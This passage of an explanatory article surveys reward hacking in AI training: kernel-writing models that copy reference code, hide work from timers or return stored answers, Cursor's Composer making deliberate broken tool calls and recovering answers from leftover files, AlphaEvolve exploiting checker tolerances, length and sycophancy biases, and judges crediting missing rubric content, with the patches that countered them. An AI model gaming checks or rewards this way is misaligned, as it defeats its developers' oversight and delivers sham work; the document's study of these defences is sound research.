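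In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted AUP to language-model agents. Calculating what such an agent could achieve under many other rewards is impractical, so they used scores from other models instead. In a text adventure game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the usefulness of each available action, and five smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 models scored it as overseers. An action's penalty was the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The penalty's weight rose after a violation and fell after safe actions, much like the Lagrange multiplier in constrained training.

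Without the penalty, 21.5 percent of actions involved avoidable ethical violations, and the agent's average reward was 54. At the strictest setting, the violation rate fell to 6.2 percent and the reward to 39.5. At the loosest setting, the violation rate fell to 12.7 percent with no loss of reward. In a second experiment, on software repairs, failures also stayed near the chosen rate, but fewer repairs succeeded.

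This version keeps AUP's arithmetic but reintroduces a list of prohibitions. Each overseer looked for a specific kind of violation, such as harm or dishonesty. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the system needed information about each violation to adjust the weight. Overman and Bayati add that their method controls a long-run rate, so it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

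Side effects are common in current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2 percent of the runs included an unauthorised change. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was still 12.8 percent. The benchmark classifies each change by whether the user had authorised it, which a measure of impact alone can't determine. A penalty on changes to the agent's abilities, for example, might be close to zero for an email sent to the wrong person.

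Researchers still build on AUP. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of it as one of five ranked objectives in a theoretical design for agents that accept correction. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes more specific safeguards for working agents. Some tools carry labels marking them as read-only or destructive, although the labels are only advisory. One system grants each tool call the least access it needs, and another blocks calls whose effects would be hard to reverse.

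## What happens when automatic checkers are patched one exploit at a time?

Developers who train models to write programs often build an automatic checker, look at what earns reward, and patch the checker each time they find an exploit. An impact measure, by contrast, is meant to cover harms that nobody has listed. Research on GPU kernels records the patching process in unusual detail. The goal in that research, to produce the same output in less time, sounds complete from the start.

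A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and carries out one step of a larger calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. AI models run the same kernels over and over, so a faster one saves time and electricity. In KernelBench, a model receives a working version of each calculation, written with the programming library PyTorch, and has to write a faster replacement. A checker runs both versions on random inputs, compares their outputs and times each version.

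Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, turned this into a reward:

$$S = C\left(0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{PyTorch}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}\right)$$

$C$ is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't, and each $T$ is a running time. A correct kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch scores 0.8, and one that takes half as long scores 2.3.

### Handing in the reference code

The formula doesn't require the model to write anything new. When Baronio and colleagues trained a small model, it often submitted PyTorch's own code. Sometimes it copied the code outright, wrote a broken kernel with PyTorch as a fallback, or defined its answer to inherit all its behaviour from the reference.

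A copy is always correct and runs at PyTorch's speed, so it gets a reward of 1.3. Honest attempts seldom scored as high. Even the project's finished model, which was much stronger, averaged only 0.40 times PyTorch's speed. That average uses the best kernel from each run of eight tries and counts runs with no correct kernel as zero.

Baronio and colleagues found that hacking typically appears when tasks exceed the model's ability. The copies are then the only answers that get any reward, so comparing answers within a group reinforces them especially strongly. They therefore switched to a more capable model, whose legitimate kernels worked often enough to be reinforced. They also gave zero reward to code that contained PyTorch's ready-made layers or the Python keywords that the fallbacks and inherited versions relied on. The keyword rule also rejects legitimate code that uses those words, but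 a kernel rarely needs them.

The stronger model found a milder exploit. Some tasks chain several operations together, and a programmer can speed them up by fusing the operations into one kernel. The model fused only the easy ones, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the one that needed the most computation, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. Its kernel did some real work and copied nothing wholesale. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving a score of zero to any answer that used a PyTorch functional operator.

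Other additions to the reward did more harm than good. When the researchers gave partial credit for code that compiled or ran, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers. When they penalized long responses in a test on another model, that model stopped writing out its reasoning within ten training steps, and its reward collapsed.

### Kernels that run but do no work

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider range of ways to avoid writing a useful kernel. The researchers sorted them into six kinds and used two defences. One is a program that starts at the submitted code's entry point, follows every name the code refers to, and gives zero reward unless it reaches at least one kernel. The last column of the table follows from that procedure.

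| Kind of hack | What the code does | Does tracing names catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation directly | Yes, if the code refers to no kernel |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never uses it | Yes |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | No |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result | No |
| No-op kernel | Adds zero or multiplies by one | No |
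| Unused output | Runs a kernel and discards the result | No |

The other defence is a judge model, which has to catch whatever the tracing misses. Its prompt lists the known kinds of hack and includes a label for unknown ones. The judge is GPT-5, the same model that Tehrani and colleagues were training, so the two may well overlook the same things.

GPT-5 still learned with these defences in place. With a single attempt per problem, it went from writing correct kernels for 43.7 percent of problems to 77 percent, and from beating PyTorch's compiler on 14.8 percent to 21.8 percent.

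Some of the faults were in the tasks. For a few KernelBench problems, a kernel could produce the right output by filling an array with a constant or skipping a redundant step. Such a kernel meets the goal exactly, since it is correct and very fast. Tehrani and colleagues used an extended version of the benchmark that excludes those problems.

### Hiding work from the clock

Timing also needed rules. A GPU can take work from several queues, called streams, and KernelBench's timer recorded only the main one. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that their model had learned to put work on extra streams, so the timer stopped before the calculation had finished. Of 250 kernels, 82 did this, which raised the overall measured speedup to 18 times.

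Li and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt would not be enough. They changed the timer to wait for every stream the code has created. With this and their other fixes, the average speedup was 3.12 times and the median was 1.42 times.

Waiting for the streams didn't catch kernels that had not started the work. Users on GitHub noticed that some of the model's code returned a placeholder, which did the calculation only when the checker compared the outputs, after the clock had stopped. Li and colleagues now require the output to be an ordinary array of numbers, already stored in the GPU's memory, before the timing ends. The model had also learned to shrink the task, for example by processing fewer items at once than the reference did.

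Because they could not foresee every exploit, Li and colleagues added two general defences. When a reward jumps sharply, a second model inspects the code and compares it with the three most similar past hacks. They also cap unusually high rewards so that no single answer dominates training. The cap also applies to legitimate answers that perform exceptionally well. For example, on a task that involved multiplying a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal, the model wrote code that skipped all the multiplications by zero and ran 64 times faster.

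Chance can also produce a high score. Li and colleagues occasionally saw false speedups from hardware fluctuations, even after timing each candidate for 30 minutes. They therefore remeasure any speedup above 3x on another GPU and accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10 percent.

### What NVIDIA's checker rejected

By March 2026, developers knew about most of these exploits, but agents were still using them. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its checks rejected 589 submissions from agents, or 14.5 percent of the total, and four exploits accounted for most of the rejections.

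| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter limits on errors in the output |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | Checking that the functions are still the originals |
| Hiding work on extra streams | 100 | 2.5% | Banning extra streams |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% | Fresh inputs at new memory addresses |

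In the most common exploit, agents calculated with 16-bit numbers and converted the result to 32 bits at the end. GPUs calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, but less exactly. This exploit is also the least clear-cut, because some problems don't need the full precision. Lin and colleagues therefore allow it if the input and output have the same number format and the output meets tight limits on error. For ordinary problems, they set those limits by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs, then allowing 25 percent more error than the reference needed.

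Any tolerance lets some wrong answers through. Tehrani and colleagues accept an output if no value is off by 0.001 or more, so an output of all zeros would pass whenever the correct values are all smaller than 0.001. Lin and colleagues reject all-zero outputs unless the reference's output is trivial too. Kernels can also interfere with the comparison. The checker in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) restores the GPU's numerical settings before it times the reference, because some candidates change them. The paper's prompt also discourages such tricks, but the researchers don't rely on it to prevent them.

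Stopping kernels from returning stored answers took several patches. Some kernels in Li and colleagues' experiments saved each result under the memory address of its input and returned it when another input appeared at the same address. The returned answer was wrong, but occasionally close enough to pass. In NVIDIA's tests, agents calculated the answer during the correctness check and returned a copy during the timed run. NVIDIA's checker now copies the inputs and shifts their addresses before every run, so an address no longer identifies an earlier input.

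Baronio and colleagues had found an accidental version of this fault. KernelBench ran the reference first, so the new kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer would then pass. They fixed this by running the new kernel first.

Lin and colleagues also use a judge to check the code for more obscure tricks. Some submissions got past source review by including machine code disguised as text. New exploits still turn up occasionally, so a person reviews any solution before it becomes a baseline for scoring others.

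One of NVIDIA's safeguards doesn't depend on knowing the exploit. For each problem, a program estimates the shortest time the hardware could possibly take:

$$T_{\text{limit}}=\max\left(\frac{\text{operations needed}}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

Lin and colleagues treat a time below this limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the estimate. Legitimate kernels can beat the limit because the estimate is based on the reference's operations and array sizes, not the arrays' values, so it could miss a shortcut like the one for the diagonal matrix. Cheats can also go unnoticed if their reported times stay above the limit. For example, if the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a cheat with a reported time of 60 would not attract attention the way one with a reported time of 10 would.

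Banning extra streams also restricts legitimate kernels, some of which may then be unable to match a baseline that uses multiple streams. Lin and colleagues accept this drawback because large AI calculations usually gain little from extra streams.

Later benchmarks tie the score more closely to real use. *CANN Bench* (2026) gives credit for speed only if the checker can attribute the measured time to the submitted kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in a complete AI system and measures how quickly and accurately that system responds. If a kernel hides work on another stream, the response is then either delayed or wrong. The timer also runs in a separate process that the kernel can't reach. Zhong and colleagues have automated the search for loopholes in kernel checkers.

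### Cursor's Composer

The same pattern appears in a commercial product. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model, Composer, partly on how customers respond to it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turns these responses into rewards, updates the model and releases the new version, all in about five hours.

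Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail the task, because it then avoided a negative reward. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task that Composer completes 20 percent of the time, an attempt with valid calls earns −0.6 on average, while an attempt with a broken call is discarded. Training would make the failed valid attempts less likely but would not penalize the broken calls, so the broken calls would become relatively more common.

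Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than trying.

In another exploit, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so banning questions would have been too restrictive. But the reward never shifted back in favour of editing, however many questions Composer asked, and without a fix the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the behaviour.

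Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, but real users complain when their work doesn't get done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for a broken tool call but less convincing for an unnecessary question, which a user may just answer. Cursor found that problem through its own monitoring.

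Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exploits in simulated tasks where an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it, with the program's tests as the reward. The tests were accurate, but the environment contained parts of the answer. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the definition of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a software interface. Cursor discovered both exploits with monitoring agents.

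Cursor also found that a negative reward does little against small mistakes in long tasks. One call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls barely changes the final reward. Cursor instead inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the error and sees how it changes the model's choice. It then trains the model to make the changed choice without the hint. This corrects a single step and adds nothing to the reward for the whole task.

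### Exact checking in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs that search for mathematical objects with unusual properties. A checker scores what the programs find, and the better programs serve as starting points for new ones. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried the system on 67 problems and encountered what they call a "cheating phenomenon".

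Some checkers could be exploited because they tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative, a checker might test it at a thousand points, and the search can then find a function that dips below zero between them. Rounding caused similar problems. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The checker accepted distances that agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, where the checker could not tell the distances apart.

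The exploit would still have worked at higher precision if the corners were closer together. The researchers' remedy for such exploits was exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic calculates a range that is certain to contain the true value, so the checker can score the worst case in that range.

The researchers took this approach with the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A program describes the sofa's movement as a list of positions, and the sofa might pass through a wall between two of them. They therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the known optimal sofa and found new designs for variants of the problem, including one in three dimensions.

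A cautious checker gives some honest solutions less credit than they deserve. *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) re-ran such a checker on a published path through a three-dimensional corridor and certified a volume of about 1.76, 1.77 or 1.82, depending on the fineness of the grid and the tolerances. All three figures can be correct because each is a lower bound on the sofa's volume. The checker also had a bug that reduced the certified volume to zero if the sofa ever moved without turning. Both faults could make a search overlook a good sofa, but neither would make the checker reward an impossible one.

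A formal proof is an even stricter check. For one family of geometric constructions, Georgiev and colleagues had a second AI system write a proof and a third translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At the time, this worked only for fairly elementary proofs, and they checked the harder ones by hand.

### Which patches held

None of these patches stopped models from trying the exploits, though the successful ones stopped the exploits from earning reward. Agents were still hiding work on extra streams eight months after Li and colleagues described the trick. The counts of rejected submissions don't include exploits that the checkers missed.

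With that caveat, the most robust patches test for the result the designer wants, regardless of how the program produces it. A timer that waits for all the work to finish covers any use of extra streams, and running the new kernel first removes the leftover answer. The proof that a sofa stays inside the corridor rules out every way of cutting through the corner. Cursor's fix for broken tool calls also counts every attempt, however it fails. Where possible, the test also runs where the submitted program can't access it.

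Weaker patches look for signs of a particular trick, such as a keyword or a kernel that the code never mentions. These patches still allowed partial fusion and kernels that add zero, and instructions in the prompt were even less effective.

Partial fusion is hard to patch because, judged only on output and timing, a program that fuses the easy steps and leaves the convolution to PyTorch is a real, if modest, improvement. Lin and colleagues required the agents that wrote their baselines to use PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues counted partial fusion as a hack because they wanted a model that could write the difficult kernels itself. The criterion "the same output in less time" didn't include that goal, so they had to enforce it with rules about the code.

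## Do penalties and rubrics hold when a model judges quality?

A checker can compare a kernel's output with a reference, but there is no reference output for a counsellor's reply or a short story. Developers who train models on such tasks usually have another model score the answers. It may be a preference reward model, which learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It gives each answer a score $r$, and its training adjusts the scores to fit

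$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If a reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time. A judge model with a rubric can be used instead. Both can give high scores to features that merely tend to accompany good answers, most famously length.

### Rewarding and penalising length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained language models against reward models for general questions, technical questions and dialogue. Answers grew longer in all three settings. On general questions, the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2 percent of the gain remained on general questions, 27 percent in dialogue and 53 percent on technical questions.

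They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56 percent of the time on general questions and 64 percent in dialogue, compared with 58 and 63 percent with the real reward model. These raters may favour long answers, but length alone doesn't explain their preferences, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48 and 52 percent of the time.

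The obvious correction is a length penalty. In two of the three settings, training with this penalty did not raise the reward. In dialogue, it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but the raters preferred them to answers from ordinary training only 44 percent of the time.

Singhal and colleagues also retrained the reward model on data balanced for length. On general questions, this removed the correlation between score and length, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than guessing, because it had relied mostly on length to judge quality. Augmenting the training data worked better on these questions, halving the correlation with no loss of accuracy.

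Benchmarks had the same bias toward longer answers. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that asking the baseline model for detailed answers instead of concise ones raised its own win rate from 22.9 to 64.3 percent. Their correction predicts the judge's choices from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate at equal length. With this correction, the same two prompts moved the win rate only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent, and the benchmark's ranking of models agreed better with human votes.

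Dubois and colleagues also foresaw a way to game the correction. A developer could cut short the answers that a model was likely to get wrong, so that the correction would attribute the losses to length. They limited the size of the length term to prevent this.

The length correction did not fix other weaknesses in the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a constant, uninformative answer designed to confuse the judge and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent, compared with 57.5 percent for the best verified model. The uncorrected rate was 76.9 percent, so the correction raised the score of this short answer.

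Reasoning models brought a new reason to penalise length, since long reasoning is slow and expensive. The Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) compares the answers sampled for each question and calculates

$$\ell_i=0.5-\frac{\text{len}_i-\text{len}_{\min}}{\text{len}_{\max}-\text{len}_{\min}}$$

A correct answer receives the length term $\ell_i$ on top of its ordinary reward, while a wrong one receives the lower of $\ell_i$ and zero, so a wrong answer gets no bonus for being short. If the ordinary reward for a correct answer is 1 and the length term has full weight, even the longest correct answer gets 0.5, which is more than any wrong answer gets.

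When every sampled answer to a question is wrong, this design still distinguishes them only by length, so training favours shorter reasoning on the questions that may need the longest. The Kimi Team found that the penalty could slow early training, so they introduced it gradually. The length penalty in the kernel experiments did more serious harm.

### A second signal that weakened the first

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which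 had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points above the candid one. If the designer adds the two signals, the flattering answer scores half a point higher overall, even though the original check is unchanged. A second measure constrains an exploit only where it scores the exploit below the intended behaviour. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so in this example they reward the exploit instead.

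OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations and a user trial looked good, though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both depended on what users liked. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't publish an experiment that removed the ratings but kept the other changes.

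### Writing new penalties during training

Nobody had to discover that reward models like long answers. Other biases are harder to predict, and may matter only once training has made them common. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, present a system called Dynalize that looks for such biases while training is under way. Each answer earns

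$$R'=r-\lambda\,(h_1+h_2+\dots+h_n)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for the answer, and $n$ is the number of penalties on the list at that point in training. The term $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds the behaviour that penalty $j$ describes, and 0 otherwise. Baldo and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so an answer with four penalised behaviours loses 2 points.

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts. It also sees the reward model's scores and which answers training is about to reinforce. It looks for flaws that the reward model seems to be rewarding, and describes each so that a judge can recognise it in a single answer. The system adds at most one new penalty at a time, and only if the flaw appears in answers to at least two prompts and no current penalty covers it. A smaller model then checks every training answer against all current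 penalties. The system retires a penalty when no answer in a step triggers it.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on two tasks. In clinical counselling, it wrote the next reply in a conversation with a patient, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored the reply. In creative writing, it wrote short stories, and a reward model trained on readers' preferences scored them. Separate benchmarks measured quality, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for writing. The end scores below are averages over steps 150 to 200.

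| Task | Training | Peak | End | Reward model's score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, its score kept rising after quality had begun to fall. With Dynalize, the reward model's score was lower but quality was higher. Dynalize's final quality scores were above the ordinary run's peaks, so stopping the ordinary run at its best point would not have done as well. The penalties didn't entirely prevent a decline, as the counselling score fell from 3.92 to 3.80 by step 200.

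GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so it might have scored answers higher simply for avoiding the habits it had penalised. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Both also rated Dynalize higher at the end, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. About half of GLM 5.2's 0.45-point lead came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated formulas. The average lead on the other four was 0.29.

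### The 20 counselling penalties

Dynalize added 20 penalties during the counselling run. Most describe ways of making a reply longer or more elaborate.

| What the model did | Penalties | Steps at which they were added |
|---|---|---|
| Explained, unasked, why a technique works or a symptom matters | 5 | 25, 57, 102, 162, 177 |
| Stacked its questions, hedged them, wrapped them in hypotheticals or offered a menu of options | 4 | 15, 37, 97, 112 |
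| Added filler, comments on its own style, disclaimers or constant dashes | 4 | 47, 62, 87, 152 |
| Restated the patient's words at length | 2 | 30, 117 |
| Gave reassurance that an exercise would be easy or need not be perfect | 2 | 167, 182 |
| Credited the patient with an insight they hadn't expressed | 1 | 5 |
| Turned to the future when the patient was talking about the present | 1 | 72 |
| Gave overly detailed instructions | 1 | 187 |

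The three most common habits (crediting patients with insights, stacking questions and opening with filler) became much less frequent but never disappeared, and their penalties stayed on the list to the end. This may be because each penalty was fixed at 0.5, so a habit that raised the reward model's score by more than that still increased the total reward. Rarer habits, including the constant dashes and both kinds of reassurance, disappeared within a few steps of being penalised.

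The first row of the table resembles the sequence of drug bans in Arbital's story. Dynalize penalised unrequested explanations five times, in slightly different words. The model may have found variants that earlier penalties missed, or the habit may have returned after a penalty was retired. Unlike in Arbital's story, the system wrote each new penalty without stopping the training run, and the only harm from a late penalty was some mildly annoying replies.

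By the end of ordinary training, which had no penalties, over 90 percent of counselling replies showed at least one of these habits. The average reply had more than four, compared with fewer than two under Dynalize. About 60 percent began with "Okay", which almost none had done at first. Dynalize's model picked up the same opening at the same rate until a penalty explicitly covered it. In the writing task, almost every story from the ordinary run contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

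In one test conversation, a patient was asked whether they had managed to pause when they felt irritated, and replied that the feeling "kinda took over". The ordinary model recapped the patient's week, explained what had gone wrong and suggested three exercises for a family brunch. Dynalize's model asked what it had looked like when the irritation took over. The ordinary model's reply might be acceptable once, but the reward model scores one reply at a time, so its score can't reflect that the patient has been getting the same kind of reply all session.

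Baldo and colleagues tested whether longer exchanges would solve this. They had the model write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so that the reward model received the earlier ones as input. Quality still rose and then fell when they used the reward model alone, and some of the same habits appeared.

They also tried repairing the reward model. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the training answers, each matching a high-scoring answer that triggered no penalty with one that triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 examples and retrained the reward model. Training against the new version, without penalties, produced the same rise and fall. When they ran Dynalize with the retrained model, the penalties it discovered were mostly different from the first set.

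The new pairs covered only exploits that the first model had found. Training against the repaired reward model then led to answers that neither set of examples covered well. The repaired reward model's accuracy on its own test set was 78.6 percent, compared with 78.5 before, so the test did not detect this problem. Dynalize can respond to new exploits, but only after they have appeared in several answers. It may also miss a flaw that the penalty-writing model doesn't recognise as one.

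### Credit for content that isn't there

Rubrics are easier for people to inspect than reward models, but a judge still has to decide whether each criterion is met. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, three more capable models from different companies checked the results against the same rubrics.

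The researchers counted only criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three checkers reject:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for question $i$. $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the training judge gives credit now but didn't at the previous check, and $J_{i,k}$ is 1 if all three checkers mark the criterion as unmet. If the model gains credit on criteria worth 10 points and the checkers unanimously reject 4 of those points, the rate is 40 percent. Because one dissenting checker excludes a case, the measure probably understates the problem.

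| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge had wrongly given credit on only about 10 percent of all medical criteria and 20 percent of science criteria. Those rates have a different denominator, but they suggest that testing a judge on the original model's answers can be misleading. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gains.

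Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake.

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three explained items, and the answer explains one |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a treatment without the required reason |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer covers the right topic but not the specific claim |

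The strong judge made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether credit depends on what an answer contains. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and had another model delete everything that met it, leaving the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. When the researchers instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 percent of cases. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting general statements did. In one case, the judge gave full credit to an answer that was supposed to ask where the patient lived but only noted that guidelines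 vary by region.

One remedy is to score each criterion three times, for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports its claims, and to count only the lowest score. The system that does this also rewords unclear criteria and changes their weights during training. With the full system, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.02 for accuracy on the difficult part of HealthBench, compared with 11.80 without the checks on content and support and 10.56 with standard GRPO. But a modified version of GRPO with a fixed rubric scored 13.28, so the evidence for changing the rubric is weaker than the comparison with standard GRPO suggests.

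### A rubric that rewards saying more

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to choose between answers from the original model and answers from the model trained on medical questions using the strong judge. The checkers did this once with the rubric and once without it. On the 432 questions where both methods produced a majority winner, the checkers preferred the trained model on 373 with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 355 without it. The same three models judged both times, so the rubric explains the reversal better than any difference in the judges' ability.

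Ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what the trained model had given up.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a list of symptoms, a particular fact or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9 percent was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. This is understandable, because it is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could be wrong, rambling or misleading.

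Under such a rubric, adding text usually raises the expected score. Suppose an extra paragraph has a one-in-four chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points, and a one-in-ten chance of introducing the answer's first error, which would lose all 4 points for accuracy. On average, the paragraph gains 1.25 points and loses 0.4. Once the answer contains one error, further errors don't lower the score.

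The trained model behaved much as this calculation predicts. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims increased. It met 42.5 percent of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6 percent, while its score on the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

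These are correlations, and the researchers didn't retrain the model with a more balanced rubric to test the explanation. There is some support for it from HealthBench, whose doctor-written rubrics put 22.5 percent of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, the trained model's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original model's, compared with 1.02 points in the first comparison. But they changed only the questions, not the rubrics used in training, so this doesn't show that training on HealthBench's rubrics would prevent padding.

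### Leaving out criteria at random

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting. A rubric is one of many lists that could express the same aims, and a model may learn the quirks of that particular list. To discourage this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of a question's criteria at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all the answers in a group on the same criteria so that their scores are comparable.

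They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them on separate benchmarks with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
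| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the peak scores and mainly reduced the decline afterwards. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Dropout also slightly reduced how often the training judge gave credit that the stronger judge did not. In medicine, removing 60 percent of the criteria was worse than removing none, probably because too few were left to represent good answers.

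Stopping early would have worked better than dropout in these runs. In both subjects, the ordinary model's peak score was higher than the late score with dropout, by 10 points in science. Finding the peak normally requires regular checks by an expensive judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues estimate it without one. They give the model the rubric, sample some answers, and measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood came closest to its with-rubric value within 100 steps of when the stronger checkers' scores peaked.

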